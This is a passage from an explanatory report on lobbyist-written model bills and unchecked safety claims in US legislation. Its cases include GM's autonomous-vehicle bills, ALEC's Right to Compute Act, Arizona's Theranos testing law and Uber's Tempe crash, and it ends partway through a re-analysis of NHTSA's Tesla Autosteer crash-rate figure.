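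Reporters also interviewed 44 legislators who had introduced or signed on to model bills, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Most knew which organisation had written the text and saw nothing wrong with using it. A quarter could not recall where the idea came from, and several more had not realised that an interest group was behind it. Kay Khan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first said she and a colleague had written a bill taxing sugary drinks. After speaking to an aide, she said the American Heart Association had apparently been helping in the background. According to the lead article, which gives the number of interviews as more than fifty, five sponsors insisted they had written their bills, although the bills had several passages almost identical to a model.

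### How text matching works

The programs behind these counts look for overlapping sequences of words. The Illinois General Assembly's *Safe Autonomous Vehicle (SAVE) Act*, a 2017 bill, defines an automated driving system as "technology installed on a motor vehicle that has the capability" to drive without human supervision. The ten quoted words contain five sequences of six words:

1. technology installed on a motor vehicle
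2. installed on a motor vehicle that
3. on a motor vehicle that has
4. a motor vehicle that has the
5. motor vehicle that has the capability

A passage of *n* words contains *n* − 5 six-word sequences. The definition in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2017) matches the Illinois definition for at least 45 consecutive words, so the two share at least 40 sequences. A bill that the Alabama Legislature considered the same year defines the same thing in 31 words and shares only one sequence with Illinois, "on a part-time or full-time basis". Chance could easily explain that one stock phrase, but not 40 overlapping sequences.

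Small changes in wording can defeat the method. If the Massachusetts drafter had written "road vehicle" instead of "motor vehicle", none of the five sequences above would match, because each contains the changed word.

The newspapers' program first reduced each word to its root, so "walked" and "walking" counted as the same. If a bill and a model shared a keyword and a six-word string, the program gave the pair a score out of 100. The score depended on the longest shared string and on the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

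An earlier tool, the Legislative Influence Detector, came from a summer data science fellowship. Data Science for Social Good, in *Tracing Policy Ideas From Lobbyists Through State Legislatures*, called it "essentially a plagiarism detector designed for state legislation". It used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which was developed to compare genetic sequences and tolerates small gaps and substitutions. It searched more than 500,000 state bills for matches with 2,400 model bills, according to a project description reposted by the blogger Durusau. The system that Burgess, Giraudy and Adar describe in *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* instead finds clusters of similar bills and reconstructs the text they probably share, which helps when a lobby group keeps its model bill secret.

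The best count for AI legislation is by Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three model bills, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one reportedly from the human-resources company Workday, and one from ALEC. They counted a bill as highly similar if its text closely matched at least ten sentences of a model bill.

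| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

That makes 25 matches at most, or 1.4 per cent of the bills. The strict threshold may have excluded some copies. Journalists at The Record had earlier linked six state bills to Workday's model. One of them, from Connecticut, fell below the threshold, while an Oklahoma bill the journalists had missed met it. The closest copy was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress that follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but omits a part on data security. The ACLU, whose researchers did the count, endorsed that bill, and the researchers say that a model bill may be good or bad.

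Similar wording is nonetheless a useful sign of similar policy. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) found that bills the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped under the same policy shared a lot of wording, as did bills by ideologically similar sponsors.

But a match can't show who copied whom, or whether both drafters used a third text, such as an engineering standard. If a legislator copied a model word for word but inserted "not" in the operative clause, the bill could score close to 100 and have the opposite effect. A match also can't show whether a claim is true, since a program scores a correct accident rate and an invented one the same way.

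### Why legislators accept supplied text

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if lobbying works by buying votes or changing minds, as people often assume. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) instead models lobbying as a matching grant of information, political intelligence and labour, which lets a sympathetic legislator do more of what she already wants to do.

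Suppose a legislator has 100 hours of staff time and cares about both roads and schools. Researching and drafting a road bill would take 60 hours, leaving 40 for schools. If a carmaker supplies the draft, the background paper and a witness, the road bill takes 10 hours, leaving 90 for schools. Without being bribed or persuaded, she may well choose the road bill over one on rail crossings, which would still take 60 hours because nobody has offered to write it.

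Hall and Deardorff's account of whom lobbyists help also suggests why legislators don't check the claims lobbyists supply. Checking would use up the time that the help was meant to save, and the legislators who receive it were already inclined to believe the claims.

Hertel-Fernandez's *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014) used two new datasets of ALEC models and found that legislators were more likely to rely on ALEC's proposals when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they also favoured business. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, he and Kashin then compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. He told the 2019 investigation that inexperienced members used copied bills more often. He also said that ALEC's advantage over its progressive rivals came from relationships as well as drafts,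 because it approached legislators soon after their first election.

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Jansa, Hansen and Gray compared the wording of laws as they spread from state to state. They found that less professional legislatures, which have fewer staff and shorter sessions, copied more of the text. This is good evidence that a legislature's capacity affects how much it copies, though these states also differ from the others in wealth, population and politics.

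Agencies have the opposite problem, too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), Wagner argued that US law requires regulators to consider whatever interested parties submit and gives those parties no reason to be brief. A company with a large technical staff can send thousands of pages, and the agency has to work through them or risk losing in court. Groups that cannot afford their own scientists gradually drop out. An overloaded regulator may therefore depend on vendors as heavily as a part-time legislator who lacks information.

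Few researchers have run experiments on real legislators. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned congressional offices to a programme that put them in contact with researchers on child and family policy. The offices in the programme valued research more afterwards, and the bills they introduced used more of it. Independent evidence can therefore get into legislation if somebody brings it to lawmakers, as lobbyists already do with their own evidence. The experiment did not test whether the offices became better at spotting false claims.

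Party also affects which evidence gets used. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), examined policy documents from congressional committees and think tanks over about 25 years. They found that committees under Democratic control were nearly twice as likely to cite scientific research as those under Republican control, and that the two sides rarely cited the same papers. A vendor's study may meet little opposition if the only people who have read the rival studies belong to the other party.

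### Why copying is often sensible

Legislators often have good reasons to copy bills. Some laws work only if several states pass the same one, such as the agreements that let doctors and nurses practise across state lines. Other models in the 2019 count required sex offenders to register with the police or made it easier for members of the armed forces to vote. "We should not spend all of our time creating the wheel," said James Sanders, a Democratic state senator in New York, who preferred to improve what already existed. Copying is also common in Congress, where Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp showed in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015) that the few bills that become law often contain text from bills that failed.

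Businesses benefit from uniform state laws too. Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and a start-up with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of obligations. Engine lobbies for start-ups, but the cost it describes is real, and it is harder on small firms than on large ones, which can afford lawyers in every state capital.

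Some legislators who spoke to reporters went further and argued that companies and interest groups have the time to study what a bill would do. That is a better reason to read their drafts than to trust their facts, because these groups also have the most to gain. When legislators copy a draft, they spread any mistakes in it as efficiently as its good rules.

### General Motors and the SAVE Act

Michigan passed its SAVE Act in December 2016. GM helped draft it, according to Vision Systems Design's *Bill backed by GM would prohibit tech companies from testing autonomous vehicles*. After Waymo and Uber objected, legislators added a way for technology companies to qualify if they had built cars certified to federal standards, tested automated cars for a million miles on public roads, and obtained $10 million of insurance. In 2017, bills with the wording from before this compromise appeared in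 at least five other states.

GM lobbyist Harry Lightsey told the Associated Press that legislators were not introducing the bills at the company's urging, but legislators in four states said GM's lobbyists had asked them to (Lowy, 2017, *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*). Lightsey also knew of at least ten states where the bills' wording was circulating, and GM regarded the wording as a model, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*.

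Lowy found modest donations, between $2,000 and $3,500 for each of the legislators she listed in Illinois and Tennessee. These sums fit Hall and Deardorff's theory better than they fit vote buying. The motive of William Ferguson, a Maryland senator, also fits the theory better. He already wanted GM to expand a factory near Baltimore and add jobs there, and GM supplied a bill that might bring them.

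Lightsey defended the limit to carmakers on safety grounds, arguing that if anyone put an unsafe driverless car on the road, the public might turn against the technology. The worry was reasonable, and Cruise's own crash in 2023 seems to bear it out. But experience of building cars does not show that a company can write software to drive them. *The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017), by four lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, pointed to California's test reports for 2016. Technology companies had driven far more automated miles there than the carmakers, and their test drivers had needed to take over less often. Companies chose their own test routes, so the takeover rates are a rough measure, but they did not support a carmakers-only rule.

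The Illinois General Assembly's *Safe Autonomous Vehicle Act* would have had a manufacturer certify itself, set the geographical limits of its own project, keep the incident records and send periodic summaries to the state and to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. The Maryland General Assembly's *Vehicle Laws* likewise asked the manufacturer to certify that its fleet met the required standards. Either bill would have made the manufacturer's self-assessment the legal test of safety, without requiring the legislature itself to claim that the vehicles were safe.

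The drafting itself was good. Smith (2017), a law professor who specialises in automated driving, praised Georgia's version in *Legislative Shout Outs to Georgia and Virginia* for working out how existing laws would apply to automated driving, but objected that it excluded developers who did not make cars. A part-time legislature would have struggled to produce anything as thorough, which helps explain why sponsors were glad to have it.

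Maryland's committee reported against the bill, and by April 2017 Michigan was still the only state to have enacted a version. But the wording stayed in drafting files, and a bill with the same title and opening definition appeared in the Illinois General Assembly that began in 2023.

### Safety claims in findings sections

Colorado turned GM down. "We didn't want to pick winners and losers," said Faith Winter, a Democratic state representative who became a lead House sponsor of a more open law. The first section of that law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Authorization for Automated Driving Systems to Control Motor Vehicles Throughout Colorado* (2017), also contains a safety claim. Legislators declared that more than 600 people had died on the state's roads in 2016 and that, because human error contributes to most crashes, automated driving "could reduce traffic fatalities by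 up to 90 percent".

That figure was already in the bill when it was first introduced (Colorado General Assembly, 2017). Legislators cut a phrase about economic growth from the clause just above it but left the figure unchanged. Neither version gives a source for it. The drafters may or may not have taken it from the consultancy McKinsey, which in 2015 had published a forecast of "up to 90 percent" for crashes.

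The reasoning in the declaration resembles that in *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment* (2017), in which the Congressional Research Service told Congress that a study by NHTSA had shown 94 per cent of crashes to be due to human error. NHTSA's researchers had recorded the last failure in the chain of events before each crash, and had warned readers not to treat it as the cause. Even if human error did cause 94 per cent of crashes, a computer would avoid that share only if it made no errors itself. Anyone who concludes that machines would prevent most deaths because people cause most crashes is therefore assuming that the machines would make few errors, which a legislature would want somebody to check.

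Nobody could have checked the forecast in 2017 by counting deaths, because Waymo had driven only about 2.5 million test miles, over which average human drivers would cause roughly 0.03 deaths. Waymo's later record on serious injuries suggests the forecast may turn out to be about right for the cars. But Colorado's 90 per cent figure was for the whole state, and reaching it would require nearly every driver to switch to a self-driving car.

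Text matching would miss this kind of copying. The Congressional Research Service, Colorado's legislators and the head of transport in Los Angeles all argued from human error, but in different words. Rules tend to be copied word for word because their legal effect depends on exact wording, while factual claims can be reworded without changing their meaning. Counts of copied bills are therefore likely to understate how far a safety claim has spread.

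Alabama's 2017 bill would have made another kind of finding, that testing autonomous vehicles was necessary to satisfy public safety concerns. This could mean that the vehicles need testing before anyone trusts them, or that safety requires the state to allow the tests. A cautious regulator would prefer the first reading, and a company asking for a permit would prefer the second.

Sometimes a bill's title makes the claim. Forty-one states and then Congress passed versions of "Right to Try", a Goldwater Institute bill giving terminally ill patients access to drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. The name implied that the law was keeping dying patients from such drugs. A consultant to Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a company that wanted access to experimental drugs, came up with the name, and the company and Goldwater paid for focus groups to test it. But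 the FDA was already granting more than 90 per cent of requests to use unapproved drugs, for about 1,000 patients a year. Any legislator could have learned this by calling the agency. When President Trump signed the federal version in 2018, he predicted that it would save hundreds of thousands of lives. By the following year, Goldwater could cite two patients and a Texas doctor's trial with 200 more.

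A model bill can also affect safety without making any claim about it, so a search for false safety claims would miss it. Car dealers' associations wrote one that would let dealers sell used cars under a safety recall as long as they disclosed the recall somewhere in the paperwork. Legislators introduced it in 11 states, and two states adopted it, according to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*.

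### The right to compute

Current model bills on AI tend to work in this second way. In March 2026, ALEC published a guide for state legislators with seven model policies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The first policy listed in the guide (ALEC, 2026) is the Right to Compute Act, which would require any government restriction on the lawful use of computers, software or AI to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. US courts use similar language when they test laws that restrict fundamental rights.

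ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* would require a state agency or city that wanted to restrict an AI product to show that the restriction was necessary, while the product's maker would not have to show anything. Laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, instead put the first duty on the developer. The ALEC act does not claim that AI is safe, and one recital mentions technology leaders' fears that some uses of powerful computers "may pose a high risk to public health and safety".

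The burden may be heavy for an agency, because the vendor often holds the evidence of risk. A legislature could escape it more easily, since it can override an ordinary statute by passing another. The act would therefore mainly restrain regulators and local councils, the officials most likely to examine a particular product.

Montana enacted the first right-to-compute law in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The five recitals in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) are the same as those in ALEC's model bill, except that ALEC's version leaves a blank for the state's name. ALEC almost certainly copied Montana, although a text-matching program would flag the legislature as copying a lobby group. ALEC wrote its model after the law, and the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming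 to Your State This Year* describes it as "essentially identical". The model also lists, among the compelling interests that can justify a restriction, making sure that infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy. Montana's law requires such a policy, but ALEC dropped the requirement and kept the reference to it. Comparing the two texts can't show who first wrote Montana's recitals.

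The clause missing from ALEC's version was the Montana law's only safety duty. As the amended title shows, Montana's bill at first required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Legislators replaced this with a requirement for a risk policy. The operator writes the policy itself after it has started using the system, and nobody outside has to review it. States that work from ALEC's version will not get the risk policy requirement.

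Other groups also promote the model, including Americans for Prosperity, whose *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) listed Montana in January as the only state to have passed it. Industry groups also recommend finished state legislation as a model. *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation* (Wham, 2026), published on a technology trade association's website, does this for chatbots.

New Hampshire nearly became the second state to enact the model with HB 1124, which "builds on the framework" of the model, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*. A House committee backed the bill 15 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. The Senate held a hearing in April and sent the bill for further study in May. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* lists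 it among the bills that did not become law.

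## Arizona: the Theranos testing law and Uber's test cars

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, had nearly all its walk-in centres in Arizona, so it sought a law there rather than a model bill that could pass in many states. In early 2015 it helped write House Bill 2645, which let people order any laboratory test without a doctor. Governor Doug Ducey signed the bill on 6 April at the company's laboratory in Scottsdale, with its founder standing behind him. That August he signed an executive order telling state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. Theranos later voided or corrected hundreds of thousands of test results. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman in Tempe.

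### Who wrote House Bill 2645

Elizabeth Holmes dropped out of Stanford University at 19 to found Theranos, which promised to run ordinary blood tests on a few drops from a pricked finger. It began selling tests to the public in November 2013 with the pharmacy chain Walgreens, and by spring 2015 it had 40 centres in Walgreens shops around Phoenix. Low prices were part of the appeal. Parloff (2015), in *Theranos jump-starts consumer lab testing*, calculated that blood tests that had just cost him $433 with good insurance would have cost $75 at Theranos.

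Arizonans could already order tests in 11 categories without a doctor's order, according to Fronteras Desk's *New Law Allows Arizonans To Get Lab Tests Without Doctor Order*. They could check their cholesterol, for example, but not get a vitamin or allergy test. The state health department listed the categories, advised by a committee of four practising doctors, two laboratory pathologists and the department's director. The bill abolished the list and let people buy any test that a licensed laboratory offered.

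Heather Carter, a Republican who chaired the House health committee, sponsored the bill. She met Holmes at the opening of a Theranos centre in her district and raised the idea herself, because her family's medical history made her want certain tests without seeing a doctor first. In 2015 she told Parloff that Theranos had co-authored the bill with her staff. In 2018 John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had exposed the company, wrote in *Bad Blood* that Theranos had practically written the bill. Carter told the Arizona Daily Star that this was inaccurate and that she had already been considering the idea on her own.

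Carter's two accounts are compatible, since a sponsor can have her own idea and still accept a company's help in drafting the bill, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict. Only the early drafts could show how much of the wording came from each side.

### What legislators asked about the tests

Holmes testified before the health committees of both chambers. The Senate committee approved the bill 7 to 0, the full Senate passed it 26 to 2, and the House gave its final approval 60 to 0, according to LegiScan's *AZ HB2645* (2015).

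An Arizona Daily Star columnist watched Holmes make the case for the bill to the House speaker, David Gowan, that March. He reported that she named two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, as members of her board. She said the bill would create free-market competition, and Gowan told her she was talking to "free-market-minded people". The meeting lasted half an hour and ended with Gowan joking that she should test the blood of one of his colleagues.

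Legislators raised some objections. Randy Friese, a Democratic representative and doctor, worried that patients would misread their results. Other doctors feared lawsuits over tests they had not ordered, and the final law protects them. The Senate health committee amended the bill to bar laboratories from billing insurers for self-ordered tests (Arizona Legislature, *Senate Amendments to H.B. 2645*, 2015).

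None of these concerns was about whether the test results would be correct. After Theranos collapsed, the same columnist wrote in This Is Tucson that neither Republicans nor Democrats had asked Holmes whether her technology worked. Eric Meyer, a doctor who led the House Democrats and sat on the health committee, had met Holmes and supported the bill. He later acknowledged that he had missed key information, and noted that Arizona has a citizens' legislature whose members earn $24,000 a year.

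The bill's opponents also seem to have overlooked whether the machines worked. The Arizona Medical Association complained to its members that the bill was "wired" from start to finish. Robert Stern, medical director of a rival laboratory, Sonora Quest, said his company had objected to offering every test to any patient without an order, according to van Blokland's *Patient Ordered Lab Tests, Post-Theranos*. Sonora Quest had the expertise and a commercial motive to question the machines. But Theranos kept its methods secret, and Parloff noted that this secrecy had already caused controversy in the profession.

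Steve Farley, a Democrat and one of the two senators who voted against the bill, said in 2018 that he had seen it as a way to try out an "unproven medical technology" on Arizonans. He said this after Theranos had failed, so it is hard to know how clearly he saw this at the time.

A legislative committee could not have tested a blood analyser, but it could have asked Theranos which tests ran on its own device, the Edison. Theranos used the Edison for only about a dozen kinds of test. It ran the rest on conventional machines made by companies such as Siemens, according to Phoenix New Times' *Author John Carreyrou Tells How Theranos Scammed Doug Ducey and Arizona*. An honest answer would have shown legislators that the finger-prick technology was a small part of the business. Holmes might have lied, but the lie would then have been on the public record.

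### Where the endorsement lay

The Arizona Legislature's *Laboratory testing; without order* (2015) has no findings section, does not mention Theranos or finger-prick testing, and does not claim that any test is accurate. It requires laboratories to tell customers in bold type that the customer is responsible for discussing the results with a doctor. The legislature relied on the word "licensed" to address quality. According to *Theranos review puts spotlight on direct-access lab testing* (Cleveland, 2015), the state health department certified laboratories to federal guidelines.

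Officials endorsed Theranos in public statements. At the signing in Scottsdale, Ducey called Holmes "a game-changer in the medical field" and praised her "new and improved technology". Carter said in a press release that Theranos "is already providing individuals better access to the ...", according to a later article in the Arizona Daily Independent. These remarks had no legal force, but few patients would have noticed that the act itself did not address the machines.

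The law also gave Theranos more potential customers, though probably fewer than its critics imply. Keown (2016), in *How Arizona Republicans Also Fell Head-Over-Heels for Theranos's Elizabeth Holmes*, wrote that the law allowed the company to open its 40 centres, but Parloff had counted all 40 two months before the law took effect on 3 July 2015. Theranos was already testing patients sent by their doctors. It had about 15 weeks to sell the newly permitted tests before Carreyrou's first article appeared on 15 October.

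The law did remove one informal check, because customers could now get a wrong result without a doctor ever seeing it. Doctors can spot a result that does not fit the patient. While investigating Theranos in Phoenix, Carreyrou heard from patients and doctors about alarming results that conventional laboratories later contradicted.

### Voided results, refunds and a conviction

Federal inspectors were the first officials to act on the problem. In late 2015 they visited the company's laboratory in Newark, California, and found deficiencies that could "pose immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", according to WGBH (2016). In May 2016 Theranos voided every result from the Edison, and Walgreens soon closed the Arizona centres. In July federal regulators moved to revoke the Newark laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from owning or operating laboratories for two years.

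The Scottsdale laboratory where Ducey had signed the law failed a federal inspection on 29 September 2016, according to *Theranos Shuts Down Last Remaining Blood-Testing Lab After Another Failed Inspection* (Keown, 2017). Five days later Theranos announced that it was closing all its laboratories, but did not mention the failed inspection.

RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Theranos eventually voided or corrected more than 830,000 results, about 11 per cent of the total. This implies a total of about 7.5 million results, but the company sold about 1.5 million tests in Arizona. One test often produces several results, which probably explains most of the difference.

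Arizona's attorney general, Mark Brnovich, hired outside lawyers to pursue Theranos over a "long-running scheme" of deception about its equipment, in the words of the state's contract (Fortune, 2017). The state alleged that the company's advertisements misrepresented the method, accuracy and reliability of its tests. In April 2017 Theranos agreed to pay $4.65 million in refunds and $200,000 in penalties (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *AG Brnovich Obtains $4.65 Million for Arizonans Who Purchased Theranos Blood Tests*).

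More than 175,000 Arizonans had bought Theranos tests. The company told the state that it had voided or corrected 10 per cent of those tests, but the refunds covered every customer who had paid, so the state did not have to trust the company's own count of its failures. That December, Brnovich's office sent out 76,223 cheques, averaging $60.92.

In January 2022 a federal jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients. One of those charges concerned $1.1 million of advertising for the Arizona centres, according to the Idaho State Bar (2022). Patients could testify that they had received wrong results, but not about how those results had affected them. Arizona's allegations about its own consumers never went to trial because the company settled.

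### The law without the company

Arizona kept the law. Carter and others still defended it as good public policy in 2016, when Theranos was in serious trouble, and their case is fairly strong. By the company's count, 27 other states already allowed people to order their own tests, though usually because no law prohibited it. Ordering their own tests lets people learn about a disease before they have symptoms, and lets those without insurance compare prices.

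Sonora Quest had opposed the bill, but it launched its own self-ordering service on 16 July 2015, less than two weeks after the law took effect. Carter later called such companies "wildly successful" with these tests, but Stern told van Blokland that they were a small part of Sonora Quest's work. When Theranos announced it was closing its laboratories, Ducey's spokesman pointed out that other companies had entered the market because of the law, according to the Associated Press's *Theranos closing labs, laying off 340 following sanctions* (2016).

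Ducey's office defended the governor less convincingly in 2018, saying that any new business model had to prove itself in the market and that companies that broke the rules should face consequences. Markets work well when customers can judge what they have bought, but a patient can't tell whether a laboratory has measured her potassium correctly unless she has a reason to suspect the result and gets a second test.

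In 2019 Carter, by then a state senator, proposed a bill that would have barred laboratories from offering a test unless they took part in proficiency testing for it, in which an outside body sends samples to laboratories and checks their answers (Arizona House of Representatives, *SB 1337*). This would have provided the independent check of accuracy that her 2015 law had left to the licensing system. Her bill presumably failed, since legislators were considering a very similar one in 2020 (Arizona House of Representatives, *HB 2433*).

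### "No special permits"

Ducey's Executive Order 2015-09 took effect on 25 August 2015, while Theranos was still in favour. It directed state agencies to support self-driving tests and required a licensed driver, authorised by the company, to monitor each car, according to the Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. It allowed the state's transport department to add rules, and it created an oversight committee both to advise the department and to help advance the technology.

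Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, just after it stopped testing in San Francisco, where California required a permit that the company had refused to seek. Ducey welcomed Uber. The Arizona Department of Transportation, which might have examined the cars, instead advertised that it did not. On 22 December it wrote in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that "part of what makes Arizona an ideal place" for such tests was that the state required no special permits or licensing.

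Uber had to register its cars like any others and make sure somebody could take control of them. Arizona did not ask for an application, a safety plan or evidence from earlier tests, so Uber did not have to persuade the state that its cars were safe, and officials had no company claim to check.

On 1 March 2018 Ducey updated the order. The announcement, carried by Yuma News Now, promised to keep Arizona a national leader in the technology "while continuing to protect public safety". The new order added some safety rules, including a requirement that a car with nobody inside be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if something went wrong, for example by pulling over and shutting down, the Arizona Daily Star reported. The company had to state in writing that its cars met this and a few other requirements.

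This was a self-assessment, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, later found that the transport department had no process for verifying it. The requirement also did not apply to cars with a person inside. Uber's test cars always had one, so the company submitted nothing.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did.

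The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to cyclist, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although its staff often encountered people doing so.

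The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, and then not to brake hard if it was too late to avoid the crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The car therefore depended on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

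The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been paying attention. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It banned phones and filmed its operators, but it rarely looked at the recordings. Its few checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash before it happened.

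### What an application might have caught

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review each application. This might not have made a difference. A reviewer who read only Uber's rules might have been satisfied by the ban on phones. Asking for the safety plan would have revealed that Uber did not have one, and asking how often the company reviewed its recordings would have been even more useful.

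Pennsylvania's experience suggests that reviewers do ask companies for more information. Uber had also tested there before the crash, when the state had no guidance on testing. The state's transport department published guidance in July 2018, and officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the department asked each for more documents or explanation before approving it. Officials said the companies wanted the permit because it served as the state's stamp of approval. Pennsylvania was offering an endorsement too, but companies had to answer questions to get it. Uber got a permit to resume testing on public roads, with two operators in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour.

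The NTSB conceded that nobody had comprehensively studied whether such state rules made testing self-driving cars safer. Other states also required little, and 21 had no rules on this testing in June 2019.

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, invited companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them, and many lacked meaningful technical information, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Uber submitted its first in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash.

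### Who had the job of checking

In both episodes Ducey's government set out to attract a company and gave no state body the job of testing its product. Theranos's blood tests were already covered by a federal inspection system with the power to close laboratories, although inspectors reported the danger only after the company had been selling tests to the public for about two years. No existing system clearly covered Uber's cars. The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but Uber's software was both part of the vehicle and its driver.

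The state could compensate most Theranos customers with refunds, but some had lost more than money. One man who had a heart attack sued, claiming that a faulty test had missed his risk. Herzberg was not Uber's customer, so letting new businesses prove themselves in the market did nothing to protect her.

Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash, and on 26 March Ducey suspended its tests in Arizona. In October he created an institute to study how to test such cars. The Arizona Daily Star reported that his chief of staff, Kirk Adams, said it had not been wrong to allow testing without answers to some of the questions Ducey was now asking. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. In 2021 legislators turned much of the March 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles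 Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

Adams had a point, because the access to public roads that attracted Uber also attracted Waymo, whose cars now have far fewer injury crashes in Phoenix than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers predicts. But Arizona required no more of Uber than of Waymo, and before the crash it had no way of telling which company was more careful.

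## The US road-safety agency and Tesla's 40 per cent figure

Arizona's officials never saw any data about Uber's cars, but NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, can order a carmaker to hand over its records. It used this power on Tesla in 2016, after a man died while driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In January 2017, NHTSA used Tesla's data to report that the company's crash rate had fallen by almost 40 per cent once cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA kept the data secret for almost two years and released them only after a statistician sued. He then found that the agency had left tens of millions of miles out of its calculation.

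### A paragraph in a defect report

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was on Autopilot, and neither it nor Brown braked. Autopilot combines Autosteer with cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and the driver has to watch the road throughout.

NHTSA opened an investigation in June into whether the car had a defect, and closed it on 19 January 2017 without identifying one. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the document that closed the case, this was not a finding that no defect existed. Most of the attached report was about automatic braking and drivers' attention. In one paragraph near the end, NHTSA compared Tesla's crash rates and concluded that the "crash rate dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". It charted the two rates but gave no counts of crashes or miles and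 no margin of error. It explained in a footnote that the rates covered all the miles the cars had driven, whether or not Autopilot was on.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the agency's sentence the same day. With the Grenfell insulation board, by contrast, a certifying body had copied the manufacturer's words. Fortune (2017) reported that the agency's data supported Musk's assertions that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives.

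### How the agency got 40 per cent

Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, gives the counts behind the claim in its re-analysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA used airbag deployments as a stand-in for crashes. Across 43,781 cars, airbags deployed 86 times in about 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 times in about 235.9 million miles after it.

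- Before: 86 ÷ 64.8 = 1.33 deployments per million miles
- After: 192 ÷ 235.9 = 0.81 deployments per million miles
- Change: 0.81 ÷ 1.33 = 0.61, a fall of 39 per cent

The division is correct, but the 64.8 million miles omit some of the miles the cars drove before Autosteer. To split a car's mileage into "before" and "after", the agency needed the odometer reading from when Autosteer was installed. Many owners already had their cars when Tesla released Autosteer as a software update, and Tesla did not supply that reading for most of those cars.

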